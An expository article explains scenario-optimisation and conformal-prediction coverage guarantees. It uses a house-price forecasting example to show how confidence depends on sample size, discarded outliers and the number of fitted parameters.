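# Scenario-approach coverage guarantees for prediction sets: how confidence depends on sample size, allowed outliers and the number of fitted parameters

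## Prediction sets, coverage and the two probabilities in the guarantee

A prediction set is a set of outcomes, usually depending on an input, that should contain the true outcome. For example, a forecaster might use a house's floor area to predict a price between €280,000 and €340,000, rather than a single figure of €310,000. This range is a prediction set, and its usefulness to a buyer depends on how often ranges made this way contain the actual price. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation from sampled data that developed in control engineering, gives a lower bound on that frequency without any model of how prices are determined. The bound holds only with some confidence because it is based on a random sample.

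Suppose a forecaster has records of 1,000 past sales and wants a band that will contain the price in 95% of new ones. The records are her calibration data, which she uses to fit the band's parameters, and N is the number of records. One simple method is to plot price against floor area, draw a straight line through the points and widen it into a strip until it contains every recorded sale. Because she built the strip to contain all 1,000 sales, the fact that it does is, on its own, little evidence that it will contain the next one.

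### Coverage varies with the calibration data

The coverage of a fitted prediction set is the probability that a new data point falls inside it, with the calibration data held fixed. The violation probability, V, is one minus the coverage. The forecaster chooses a tolerated violation probability ε, here 0.05, so her target coverage is 1 − ε. Once she has collected the sales data and drawn the strip, its coverage is a single number. She can measure the strip's width, but she can't calculate its coverage because that depends on the unknown distribution of future sales.

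A "new data point" here means a floor area and a price together. Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009) call coverage "reliability" in *Interval Predictor Models* and point out that it is not conditional on a given input. If one sale in seven is a large villa, a strip that contains the prices of 99% of ordinary houses and only 71% of villas still has 95% coverage.

Before the data arrive, the coverage is random, because a different sample would produce a different prediction set. Campi and Garatti (2011) work through a one-dimensional example in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*. Fifteen numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the prediction set is everything up to the largest. If the largest is 0.97, the coverage is 97%. If it is 0.78, the coverage is 78%, even though the method and the distribution are the same. The coverage falls below 80% only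 when all fifteen numbers are below 0.8, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

### The next point and the unlucky sample

The guarantee that the scenario approach provides has this form:

P(coverage ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − β

The confidence parameter β is an upper bound on the probability, over draws of the calibration data, that the coverage falls below its target. The confidence is 1 − β. In the example with fifteen numbers, ε is 0.2 and β is 0.035.

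The formula contains two probabilities. The inner one is the coverage, and ε limits how often the next data point may fall outside the set. The outer one is over calibration sets, and β limits the chance of drawing what Campi and colleagues call a "bad" sample. The house-price forecaster might have a guarantee with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001. If a great many forecasters used her recipe, each with a separate record of 1,000 sales from the same market, at most about one in a thousand would get a strip that covers less than 95% of new sales. The other strips would meet the target, but they could still miss up to one new sale in twenty. Lowering β makes bad strips rarer but doesn't change how many new sales a good strip may miss.

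Different fields have different names for this kind of statement. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, describe it as a two-layer probability assessment. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, calls it a calibration-conditional certificate. Learning theorists say "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε.

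Much of the literature on prediction sets offers something weaker, an average guarantee, also called marginal coverage:

E[coverage] ≥ 1 − ε

The expectation is over the calibration data, as *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) states. Equivalently, if we draw the calibration data and one further point together, the further point falls inside the set with probability at least 1 − ε. This single-probability guarantee is the usual one for split conformal prediction, which scores how badly each calibration point fits a fixed predictor and sets one threshold on the scores.

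A method can satisfy an average coverage guarantee of 95% by covering 99% for half of all calibration sets and 91% for the other half, but half its users would then have a prediction band that falls short of 95%. For this reason, Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* that safety-critical applications need the version of the guarantee with explicit confidence. A hospital or carmaker typically calibrates only once, so an average over calibration sets it never drew gives it limited assurance.

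Markov's inequality can turn an average violation probability into a confidence, but the resulting bound can be loose. The inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can exceed a given multiple of its mean. In the example with fifteen numbers, a sixteenth number falls outside the set when it is the largest of the sixteen. By symmetry that has probability 1/16, so the average violation probability is 6.25%. Markov's inequality then bounds the chance of a violation probability above 20% by 0.0625/0.2, or about 31%, while the true chance is 3.5%. Calafiore and Campi (2005) used this method for their first result on confidence in *Uncertain convex programs*. Most of the later theory avoids this looseness by working out the distribution of V instead of using only its mean.

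### Fitting a set as a scenario program

The recipe for the strip is an optimisation problem. Write the floor area of sale i as xᵢ and its price as yᵢ, let a + bx be the centre line, and let h be half the vertical width. The forecaster solves:

minimise h over a, b and h, subject to |yᵢ − (a + bxᵢ)| ≤ h for i = 1, …, N

There is one constraint for each recorded sale, and a program of this kind, with one constraint per sampled data point, is a scenario program. The number of parameters fitted to the calibration data is the optimisation dimension d, which is 3 here. In general form the problem is:

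minimise J(θ) over θ in ℝᵈ, subject to θ ∈ Θᵢ for i = 1, …, N

θ is the list of parameters, J measures the size of the prediction set, and Θᵢ collects the parameter values for which the set contains data point i. A new data point brings a constraint of its own, and it falls outside the prediction set precisely when the fitted θ violates that constraint. This is where the term "violation probability" comes from, and it is why a theorem about unseen constraints is also a theorem about coverage.

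Engineers devised these programs for a different purpose, to find designs that work under every condition in an infinite range, or under all but a small fraction of conditions. Calafiore and Campi observed that both problems are generally computationally intractable. Requiring the design to work only under N sampled conditions gives a problem that standard software can solve. The open question was what fraction of the unsampled conditions would make the resulting design fail.

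The classical theorems require the program to be convex, meaning that J is a convex function and that any weighted average of two parameter choices satisfying a constraint also satisfies it. The strip qualifies because if two strips both contain a given sale, so does the strip whose a, b and h are the averages of theirs. Campi and colleagues show that richer bands also qualify, including one whose width grows with the size of the input, which would suit a market where expensive houses vary more in price.

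Only a few data points determine the result. In the strip problem, three sales touch the edges and determine the strip, and removing the other 997 would not change it. A calibration point is a support point if removing it would change the fitted solution. A convex program with d parameters has at most d support points, and it is fully supported if it has exactly d with probability one. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) compares the strip with the smallest disk that contains all the points. Both have three parameters. The strip is fully supported, but the disk is not, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter can sometimes determine it alone. Many of the results also require the program to be nondegenerate, which means that, with probability one, solving it with only the support points gives the same solution.

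If every calibration point had to lie inside the strip, one house sold within a family for a nominal sum would widen the strip for all the others. The forecaster can therefore let k calibration points, the allowed outliers, stay outside and enforce the other N − k constraints. These outliers need not be errors. Campi and colleagues mention stock returns, where an interval with 60–70% confidence may be more useful than a 99% interval too wide to reveal any trend.

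### The binomial sum

One expression recurs in nearly all the guarantees. The binomial sum B(m; N, ε) is the probability of at most m successes in N independent trials, each with success probability ε:

B(m; N, ε) = Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, m

A "success" here is a data point that falls outside the set. B(1; 10, 0.2) is the sum of two probabilities. The probability that no point falls outside is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, and the probability that exactly one does is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.268. Their sum is 0.376.

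Suppose a band has a true violation probability of 20% and someone checks it on ten fresh points. More than a third of the time, at most one point falls outside and the band appears to have 90% coverage. With a hundred fresh points and at most ten allowed outside, the probability of this mistake is B(10; 100, 0.2), which is below 0.6%.

The forecaster fitted the band to the calibration points, so they are not fresh. The scenario guarantees still use the same sum to bound β, with an m that grows with both k and d. Campi and Garatti give the example of a strip that contains all of 1,650 points drawn from an unknown density. The probability that it covers less than 99% of the distribution is B(2; 1650, 0.01), or about 10⁻⁵. For the disk, 10⁻⁵ is an upper bound, because the disk is not fully supported.

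### Independence, and what "distribution-free" means

The guarantee with confidence 1 − β assumes that the calibration points and the new point are independent draws from one distribution. Sales of ten identical flats in one building in the same week are not independent, so they carry less information than ten unrelated sales. If prices rise after calibration, new sales no longer come from the distribution that produced the calibration data. Campi and colleagues extend their bound to sequences in which observations more than M steps apart are independent, but the effective number of points is then divided by roughly M + 1.

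The average guarantee holds under the weaker condition that the points are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The symmetry argument above for the sixteenth number used only this condition.

The distribution can be anything, and the forecaster need not know it. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) gives "agnostic" and "distribution-free" as the usual names for this property. New points must still come from the same distribution as the sample. Calafiore and Campi stress that the same probability both generates the sample and measures how small the violation is.

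Campi and colleagues explain how 1,000 observations can support a claim about a distribution that could take any form between and beyond them. They concede that, for any data already collected, one can construct a data-generating mechanism that agrees with every observation and makes the band unreliable. But that mechanism would hardly ever have produced those data, because every observation would have had to land in the region where the band is right. For a band fixed in advance with a violation probability of 5%, the chance that 1,000 independent points all fall inside is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻²³. A fitted band needs a correction because it was chosen using the data, and the size of the correction depends on d and k. The parameter β accounts for the remaining risk that the band is unreliable, and without it a guarantee would need some assumption about the mechanism.

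Knowledge of the market still helps the forecaster, because her band will be narrower if she chooses a curve that follows the true relation between area and price. A poor choice of curve makes the band wider but doesn't affect the guarantee, and she can check the width before she publishes anything.

### A short history

Calafiore and Campi introduced the sampled program and its violation probability in 2005, with a bound on the average. Their 2006 paper on robust control design gave a much sharper bound on the confidence. Campi and Garatti found the exact law for fully supported programs in 2008. Work on interval predictors in 2009 applied the theory to prediction from observed data, and Campi and Garatti treated discarded points in general in 2011. Conformal prediction had been developing separately in machine learning and statistics since the late 1990s. O'Sullivan and colleagues presented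 their 2025 paper as the first formal connection between the two fields. Also in 2025, Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues used scenario bounds in *Zono-Conformal Prediction* to calibrate many parameters of a multi-dimensional set at once. Calafiore extended the connection to programs with discarded points in March 2026. In April 2026, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* showed that scenario and conformal methods with matched parameters return identical estimates of the states a system can reach. The multi-variable framework of May 2026 made split conformal prediction a special case of a scenario program with several parameters.

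## One calibrated threshold: where the binomial sum comes from

Suppose the forecaster already has a pricing formula f, which she fitted to an older batch of sales and won't change. Of the strip's three parameters she then has only the half-width h left to fit to her 1,000 calibration sales, so d = 1. For each calibration sale she computes a score, which here is the size of the pricing error in euros:

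sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

She sorts the scores, drops the k largest and sets h to the largest score that remains, the (k + 1)th largest of all N. Her prediction set for a house with floor area x runs from f(x) − h to f(x) + h. A new sale falls inside it exactly when its score is at most h, so the coverage depends only on where h lies in the distribution of the scores.

### Counting the scores beyond a fixed point

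Let F(t) be the probability that a new sale has a score of at most t, so the coverage is F(h). Let q be the true (1 − ε) quantile of the scores, meaning the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, q is the half-width the forecaster would choose if she knew the whole market. She doesn't know q, but it is a fixed number that doesn't depend on her sample.

The coverage misses its target exactly when h is smaller than q. Since h is the (k + 1)th largest score, this means that at most k of the N scores are as large as q. If the scores have a continuous distribution, each of them is as large as q with probability ε, independently of the others. The number of such scores is therefore binomial, and the probability that it is at most k is the binomial sum:

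P(coverage < 1 − ε) = B(k; N, ε)

So β = B(k; N, ε), and because this is an equality, no smaller β would be correct for continuous scores. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because the proof uses only that a share ε of the scores lies beyond q, which is true by definition.

The forecaster used the calibration points to set her threshold h, but the proof compares them only with q, which does not depend on the data. The points can therefore be treated as fresh draws in that comparison.

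The earlier example with fifteen uniform numbers was the case k = 0, with a failure probability of 3.5%. If the set reaches only to the second largest number, then k = 1 and the failure probability rises to B(1; 15, 0.2) = 16.7%, which is the earlier figure plus 15 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁴.

Two conditions are easy to overlook. The scores must be independent, not merely exchangeable, because otherwise the count beyond q need not be binomial. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the quantiles of an exchangeable sample may stay far from the true ones however large the sample is. The forecaster must also fix k and ε before seeing the scores. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) criticises a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal on verifying the safety of neural-network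 systems for letting such a quantity depend on the calibration data. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the same objection.

### Tied scores

If many sales can have exactly the same score, the score distribution has jumps, and q may fall on one. The probability that a score is at least q can then exceed ε, which makes it less likely that at most k scores reach q. B(k; N, ε) therefore becomes an upper bound on the failure probability.

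The bound can be far below the actual confidence. Suppose the forecaster rounds every error to the nearest €10,000, and in the whole market 93% of errors are at most €40,000 and 97% are at most €50,000. No threshold has a coverage between 93% and 97%. With k = 49, she reaches 95% whenever at least 50 of her 1,000 scores exceed €40,000. That happens with probability 1 − B(49; 1000, 0.07), or about 99.6%, while the formula guarantees only 52%. The extra confidence comes with a band that covers at least 97% of sales when she wanted 95%.

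Coppola and Mazo consider an extreme case of ties, in which scores can only be 0 or 1, where 1 might mean that a simulated vehicle crashed. They use two calibration points and, in the notation used here, k = 1, so the threshold is the smaller of the two scores. If both runs crash, the threshold is 1 and the prediction set contains every possible outcome. Otherwise it contains only the safe outcomes. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.3 and the target coverage is 80%. The set of safe outcomes covers only 70%, so the method meets its target only when both runs crash, which has probability 0.09. The theorem guarantees a probability of at least 1 − B(1; 2, 0.2) = 0.04, so it is correct, but the only set that meets the target is the one containing every outcome. Coppola and Mazo conclude that engineers cannot use the theorem to estimate a crash probability, and that several recent papers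 on control systems had done so.

### The Beta law of coverage

The counting argument gives the chance of missing one target. The whole distribution of the coverage takes only a little more work. Replace each score by F(sᵢ), the share of the market with a score no larger. When the scores are continuous, these N values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever F was. The coverage F(h) is the (N − k)th smallest of them, and the distribution of that order statistic is a standard result:

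coverage ~ Beta(N − k, k + 1)

The density of the coverage at c is proportional to cᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻¹(1 − c)ᵏ, because for the coverage to equal c, one value must lie at c, N − k − 1 values below it and k above it. The binomial sum is the probability that this Beta variable falls below 1 − ε. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves the identity by noting that both expressions give the probability of the same event. Standard software can work with either form. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, for example, uses the inverse Beta distribution function to find how many calibration points a given β requires.

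The mean follows from symmetry. The N uniform values cut the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps, and each gap has the same average length, 1/(N + 1). The prediction set leaves out the k + 1 gaps above the threshold, so:

E[V] = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

For fifteen numbers and k = 0, this gives the 1/16 found earlier. The standard deviation of the coverage is the square root of (N − k)(k + 1)/((N + 1)²(N + 2)). For a fixed share of outliers, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

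Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with ties, the coverage stochastically dominates the Beta law, meaning it is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be without ties.

### Tolerance limits

Statisticians knew this law decades before anyone wrote about conformal prediction. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, had asked how to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. Samuel Wilks responded with tolerance limits, named after the tolerances allowed for manufactured parts. His 1941 paper *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* concerns the range between the smallest and largest items in a sample. According to *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes*, his equation gives the sample size at which this range encloses a desired proportion of any continuous population with a specified probability.

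The range leaves out two of the N + 1 gaps, one at each end, so by the same symmetry argument, the chance that it encloses less than 1 − ε of the population is B(1; N, ε). Enclosing at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence requires a sample of at least 93.

Wilks's result assumed that the population had a continuous density. Scheffé and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, weakened the assumption to a continuous distribution function and then modified the limits so that they hold for any distribution, including those with ties. Wilks's 1948 survey, *Order statistics*, also lists Abraham Wald's extension of the method and a 1947 paper in which John Tukey calls the gaps "statistically equivalent blocks".

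Vovk carried these results over to conformal prediction. Inductive conformal predictors, another name for split conformal prediction, until then had a proven guarantee only on average. He showed that the unmodified method also satisfies a guarantee with explicit confidence. The binomial sum gives this confidence, and for continuous scores the binomial condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Vovk gives a direct proof close to the one above, and in an appendix he derives the result from the older theory. Once the predictor is fixed, one applies a one-sided version of Wilks's limits to the calibration scores and includes every outcome whose score falls within the limit.

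### Split conformal prediction as a one-variable program

In the language of scenario programs, the forecaster's recipe is:

minimise h, subject to sᵢ ≤ h for every calibration point i except the k with the largest scores

The program has one variable, and its only support point is the sale with the largest remaining score. Without ties, the program is fully supported. O'Sullivan and colleagues treat the outliers as removed one at a time. They solve the program, remove the single support point, and repeat until k points have been removed. Each removed score lies strictly above every later threshold. A general theorem on scenario programs with discarded constraints usually gives only an upper bound on the failure probability, but under this condition the bound holds with equality and reproduces B(k; N, ε).

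The authors then set k by the usual conformal rule. To get an average coverage of at least 1 − ε, split conformal prediction takes as its threshold the score ranked ⌈(1 − ε)(N + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. The number of scores above it is:

k = N − ⌈(1 − ε)(N + 1)⌉

For this k, the mean violation probability (k + 1)/(N + 1) is at most ε, and equals ε if ε(N + 1) is a whole number. This is the standard average guarantee, which O'Sullivan and colleagues recover from scenario theory as their Theorem 5. Their Theorem 6 uses the same k and also gives the confidence. Calafiore derives both results for this program from order statistics, without the theorem on discarded constraints, and identifies the resulting distribution as the one behind one-sided split conformal calibration.

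In Theorem 6, the rule for the average determines k, and the binomial sum then gives β. The user does not choose β, and it may be much too large to be useful.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

The forecaster has N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. The conformal rule gives ⌈950.95⌉ = 951, so she sets her threshold at the 951st smallest error and k is 49. Her mean violation probability is 50/1001, just under 5%, as the rule guarantees. But β = B(49; 1000, 0.05), which is about 0.48. If she reports a "95% prediction band" using this standard method, there is only about a 52% chance that the band covers at least 95% of new sales.

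The band's coverage is still likely to be close to 95%. It follows a Beta(951, 50) law, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. In about nineteen calibrations out of twenty, the coverage would lie between 93.6% and 96.3%, and the chance that it falls below 94% is about 8%. The difference between 94.5% and 95% might not matter to a buyer, but it probably would to a regulator who has written 95% into a rule. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains the distinction in terms of the Beta law, noting that the average guarantee controls only the law's mean, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration sample occurs.

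To get a high confidence, the forecaster has to drop fewer points. The binomial sum tells her how many she can afford.

| Requirement | Largest k | B(k; 1000, 0.05) | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of 95% | 49 | 0.48 | 95.0% |
| β ≤ 0.1 | 40 | 0.081 | 95.9% |
| β ≤ 0.01 | 34 | 0.0093 | 96.5% |
| β ≤ 0.001 | 29 | 0.00072 | 97.0% |
| β ≤ 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 97.9% |

For β ≤ 0.001 she can leave out at most 29 sales, because with 30 the sum is 0.00128. The mean coverage at k = 29 is 1 − 30/1001, or 97.0%, so this confidence requires average coverage two percentage points above the target. How much this widens the band in euros depends on the distribution of the errors. If they were normal, a band that covers 97% would be about 11% wider than one that covers 95%, which seems a modest increase for cutting the chance of a shortfall from 48% to less than 0.1%.

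Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same adjustment as running split conformal prediction at a stricter nominal level, and show that the necessary margin shrinks as 1/√N. With 100,000 calibration sales, a mean coverage of about 95.2% would be enough for β ≤ 0.001.

The exact sum is worth computing because its simpler substitutes let the forecaster drop fewer sales. Vovk's first version of his theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent quantities can be from its mean. This version requires more than ln(1/β)/(2ε²) calibration points, which is about 1,380 for ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001. With 1,000 points it therefore gives her no guarantee at these levels, even if she drops no sales, although the true failure probability at k = 0 is only 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰. Vovk calls this version "somewhat crude" and also mentions a bound that works better for small ε.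 That bound would let her drop 18 sales in this example, compared with 29 for the exact sum.

Vovk's own experiment closely matches the running example. He trained a spam filter on 2,602 messages, calibrated it on 999 and tested it on another 1,000, with a nominal error rate of 5%, which again gives k = 49. He did this for eight random splits of the data. The test error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, and six of the eight were above 5%. Some of this spread comes from the test sets, since an error rate measured on 1,000 messages has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points even when the true rate is exactly 5%. Vovk concludes that the guarantee is "not grossly violated". He adds that the eight splits are not completely independent and that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors. Eight splits are too few to test the Beta law, but they give an idea of how far the error rate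 after a single calibration can be from its nominal level.

When the calibration set is small, the coverage of a single band can differ widely from the average. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, study models that stand in for expensive engineering simulations. An aircraft designer may want a separate error band for each region of the airframe, and some regions have very few data points. With N = 20 and a 95% average target, the conformal rule gives k = 0 and a mean coverage of 20/21, or 95.2%. Yet the chance that the coverage is below 90% is 0.9²⁰, about 12%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose calibrating for the coverage of the single predictor the designer will use, and they show that their method approaches the standard one as the calibration set grows. With only 20 points, though, no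 choice of k gives 95% coverage with high confidence, because even at k = 0 the failure probability is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The designer would have to collect more data or accept a lower target.

### Why the pricing formula had to be fixed first

The argument requires q to be the same number whatever the calibration data turn out to be. This is true only because the forecaster fitted her pricing formula to other sales. If she tried two formulas and kept the one with the smaller errors on the calibration sales, those errors would tend to be smaller than the errors on new sales. Even the average guarantee no longer holds in this case, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise.

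Full conformal prediction avoids a separate training set by recomputing the scores with the new point included. It treats all the points symmetrically, so it keeps the average guarantee, but its scores are no longer independent. Vovk left open whether it also has a guarantee with explicit confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in general it does not. When the inputs have a continuous distribution, one can construct a score for which the coverage is zero with probability close to ε. With a 95% target, nearly one calibration set in twenty would produce a prediction set that misses essentially every new point, and the average coverage would still be 95%. The construction is artificial and is little evidence about the scores people use, but it shows that symmetry alone is not enough to prove such a guarantee for several fitted parameters, where the data influence the scores themselves.

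## Several calibrated parameters: how the optimisation dimension enters

To calibrate a single threshold, the forecaster first had to set some sales aside and fit her pricing formula to them. If records are scarce, she may prefer to fit all three of the strip's parameters, a, b and h, to all 1,000 sales at once. In *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, Lützow and colleagues say a main reason for fitting several parameters together is that it needs less data, since most conformal methods need one data set to shape the prediction set and another to calibrate it.

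The proof for one threshold fails here because the centre line changes with the data, which changes the scores and their quantile q. The scenario approach instead counts the support points, the few sales whose removal would change the strip. Suppose for now that k = 0, so the strip must contain every calibration sale.

### The sales that hold the strip in place

Each sale is a dot in a plane, with floor area on the horizontal axis and price on the vertical axis. The forecaster draws one line above all the dots and a parallel line below them, then moves the lines together vertically until each touches a dot. Suppose the lower line's dot is further to the right than the upper line's. The forecaster can then narrow the strip between the lines by tilting both downwards to the right, until one line rests on two dots and the other touches a third dot that lies horizontally between them. These three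 dots are the support points, and removing any one of them allows the strip to narrow again.

Duplicate sales can reduce the number of support points. If two sales have the same area and price and both lie on the lower line, removing either one leaves the strip unchanged. Neither is then a support point, although removing both would change the strip. Such duplicates have probability zero when area and price have a joint density. Campi and Garatti define a fully supported program as having d support points "with probability 1" because any sample could in principle contain the same point many times.

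### Why a convex program has at most d of them

Suppose the strip had four support points. If the forecaster removed the first, she could find a narrower strip that contains all the other sales. Call its parameters θ₁, and let θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ be the parameters she gets by removing each of the other three in turn. With the original solution θ*, these make five points in a three-dimensional parameter space.

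Radon's theorem states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups that share a weighted average. With four points in a plane, for example, either one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Let z be the shared weighted average of the two groups of strips.

The strip with parameters z contains every sale. At most one of the five strips misses any given sale, so in at least one of the two groups every strip contains it, and by convexity the average of that group does too. The strip z is also narrower than the original, because it is an average of the group without θ*, and every strip in that group is narrower than the original. This contradicts the assumption that the original is the narrowest strip containing all the sales, so four support points are impossible.

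The same argument works for any d, but it requires convexity. If averaging two acceptable parameter choices can give an unacceptable one, as with the weights of a neural network, the number of parameters need not limit the number of support points. Campi and Garatti trace the bound to a 1969 paper in which V. L. Levin applied Helly's theorem, a closely related result, to convex programming.

### The 2008 theorem

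For a convex program that keeps all N calibration points, Campi and Garatti prove that:

P(coverage < 1 − ε) ≤ B(d − 1; N, ε)

This holds with equality for fully supported programs, so β = B(d − 1; N, ε) is the smallest correct value for them. The points must be independent draws from one distribution, and the program must have a solution. If it has several, the theorem still holds as long as the user always picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

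With N = 1,000, d = 3 and ε = 0.05, the forecaster gets β = B(2; 1000, 0.05), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. This is far more confidence than she needs, so she can accept a larger β to guarantee higher coverage. At β = 0.001, she can state that her strip covers at least 98.8% of new sales.

The formula is the one-threshold result B(k; N, ε), where k is the number of allowed outliers, with k replaced by d − 1. For a fully supported program, the distribution of the coverage matches too. It is Beta(N − d + 1, d), so a strip that contains all 1,000 sales has the same coverage distribution as a fixed pricing formula whose threshold leaves out the two largest errors. Each additional parameter lowers the coverage as much as dropping one more point does in the one-threshold method. At a 95% target and β ≤ 0.001, the forecaster can drop 29 sales if she calibrates one parameter, or fit 30 parameters if she drops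 none.

The theorem covers only the optimal solution. The forecaster may safely widen her optimal strip, because the wider strip contains the optimal one. But if she chose a different strip around the same 1,000 sales because its slope looked more plausible, the theorem would give her no guarantee. Calafiore and Campi contrast the theorem with bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how rich a family of sets is. VC bounds can cover every solution that satisfies the sampled constraints. However, they require a bound on the VC dimension, which is often hard to find, and they don't apply when that dimension is infinite, as it can be for convex constraints.

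### Proof for fully supported programs

An older and cruder bound helps to explain the proof. Campi and colleagues describe the reasoning behind it. At most d points determine the fitted set, so there are (N choose d) candidate sets. If a candidate has a violation probability above ε, the chance that all the other N − d points fall inside it is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Adding up over the candidates gives:

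β = (N choose d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ

For the forecaster's strip, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁴, more than 100,000 times the exact value. For Campi and Garatti's strip around 1,650 points, with ε = 0.01, it is 48.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The calculation treats every candidate as bad, with a violation probability only just above ε. The 2008 proof instead derives the actual distribution of the candidates' violation probabilities.

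For any m ≥ d, we can sort samples of m points into (m choose d) classes according to which d points are the support points. Full support means that, with probability one, a sample belongs to exactly one class. The classes are equally likely because the points are independent draws from one distribution and their numbering is arbitrary. Each class therefore has probability 1/(m choose d).

The next step is to calculate the same probability in another way. Consider the class in which the first d points are the support points. A sample belongs to it exactly when the solution fitted to the first d points alone already satisfies the constraints of all the others:

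- If the first d are the support points, one can remove the others one at a time without changing the solution, until only the first d remain. The solution fitted to those d is then the solution for the whole sample, so it satisfies every constraint.
- If the solution fitted to the first d points satisfies all the other constraints, adding those constraints doesn't change it. None of the later points can then be a support point, and only the first d are left.

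Let v be the violation probability of the solution fitted to the first d points, and let F be its distribution function. With those points held fixed, each further point falls inside the set with probability 1 − v, so all m − d of them do with probability (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Averaging over v gives the probability of the class:

∫ (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(v) = 1/(m choose d), for every m ≥ d

The integral runs from 0 to 1. Its values for m = d, d + 1, d + 2 and so on are the successive moments of 1 − v. The unknown distribution of the data can affect them only through F, yet the right-hand side is the same for every data distribution. Since the moments of a distribution on a bounded interval determine it completely, only one F can satisfy all these equations. Integration by parts confirms that it is:

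F(v) = vᵈ

The narrowest strip around three random sales misses three quarters of the market on average and has a 1/8 chance of covering at least half. Both figures hold in every market for which the program is fully supported.

Now return to the N calibration points. The fitted set has a violation probability above ε if, in one of the (N choose d) classes, the d support points give v > ε and the other N − d points all fall inside. Since F has density d·vᵈ⁻¹:

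P(V > ε) = (N choose d) ∫ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ · d·vᵈ⁻¹ dv, integrated from ε to 1

Each integration by parts produces one term of the binomial sum. When d = 2, the right-hand side is N(N − 1) times the integral of v(1 − v)ᴺ⁻². One integration by parts turns it into Nε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ + (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is B(1; N, ε). For general d, the result is B(d − 1; N, ε).

### Programs with fewer support points

The smallest disk around a set of points has three parameters but sometimes only two support points, so its samples don't all fall into classes of three. Campi and Garatti handle this by enlarging a ball around the solution in parameter space until it touches the boundaries of d constraints. They count a new point as violating the ball if its constraint excludes any part of the ball. Because the solution is the ball's centre, any new point that violates the solution also violates the ball. If exactly d points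 determine the ball, essentially the same proof gives B(d − 1; N, ε) as its exact failure probability, and the solution's failure probability can't be larger.

In the remaining cases, several constraints line up so that the growing ball reaches them at the same moment. Campi and Garatti handle these cases by "heating", which moves every constraint by a small random amount. The shifts break such coincidences with probability one, so the bound applies to the shifted program. As the shifts shrink to zero, the shifted solution converges to the original one, and any sample that gives a bad original solution also gives a bad shifted one once the shifts are small enough. The bound therefore holds for the original program too. With k = 0, the theorem does not require the program to be nondegenerate, and a shortage of support points can only improve the coverage.

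### The mean violation probability

The mean needs none of these integrals. Add the new point to the calibration data and imagine solving the program with all N + 1 points. If the new point lies inside the set fitted to the other N, adding it changes nothing, so it isn't a support point of the larger program. If it lies outside, the solution has to move to accommodate it, so it is one. The new point therefore violates the fitted set exactly when it is a support point of the larger program. If the points are exchangeable, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be a support point, and at most d of them are:

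E[V] = E[number of support points among N + 1]/(N + 1) ≤ d/(N + 1)

For a fully supported program, the mean equals d/(N + 1), which is 3/1001, or 0.3%, for the forecaster's strip. Calafiore and Campi applied Markov's inequality to this bound to derive a confidence statement that requires 59,999 sales for a three-parameter program with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001. The 2008 theorem requires only 220 sales for the same program and values.

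O'Sullivan and colleagues obtain the same bound from conformal prediction for fully supported programs. Their Theorem 4 uses the value of the constraint function as the score. For the strip, the score of a sale is |y − (a + bx)| − h, with a, b and h refitted to the calibration sales plus the candidate new sale. The score is zero for a sale on the edge of the strip and negative for a sale inside it. Their conformal rule accepts the candidate if more than d of the N + 1 scores, including the candidate's, are at least as high as the candidate's score.

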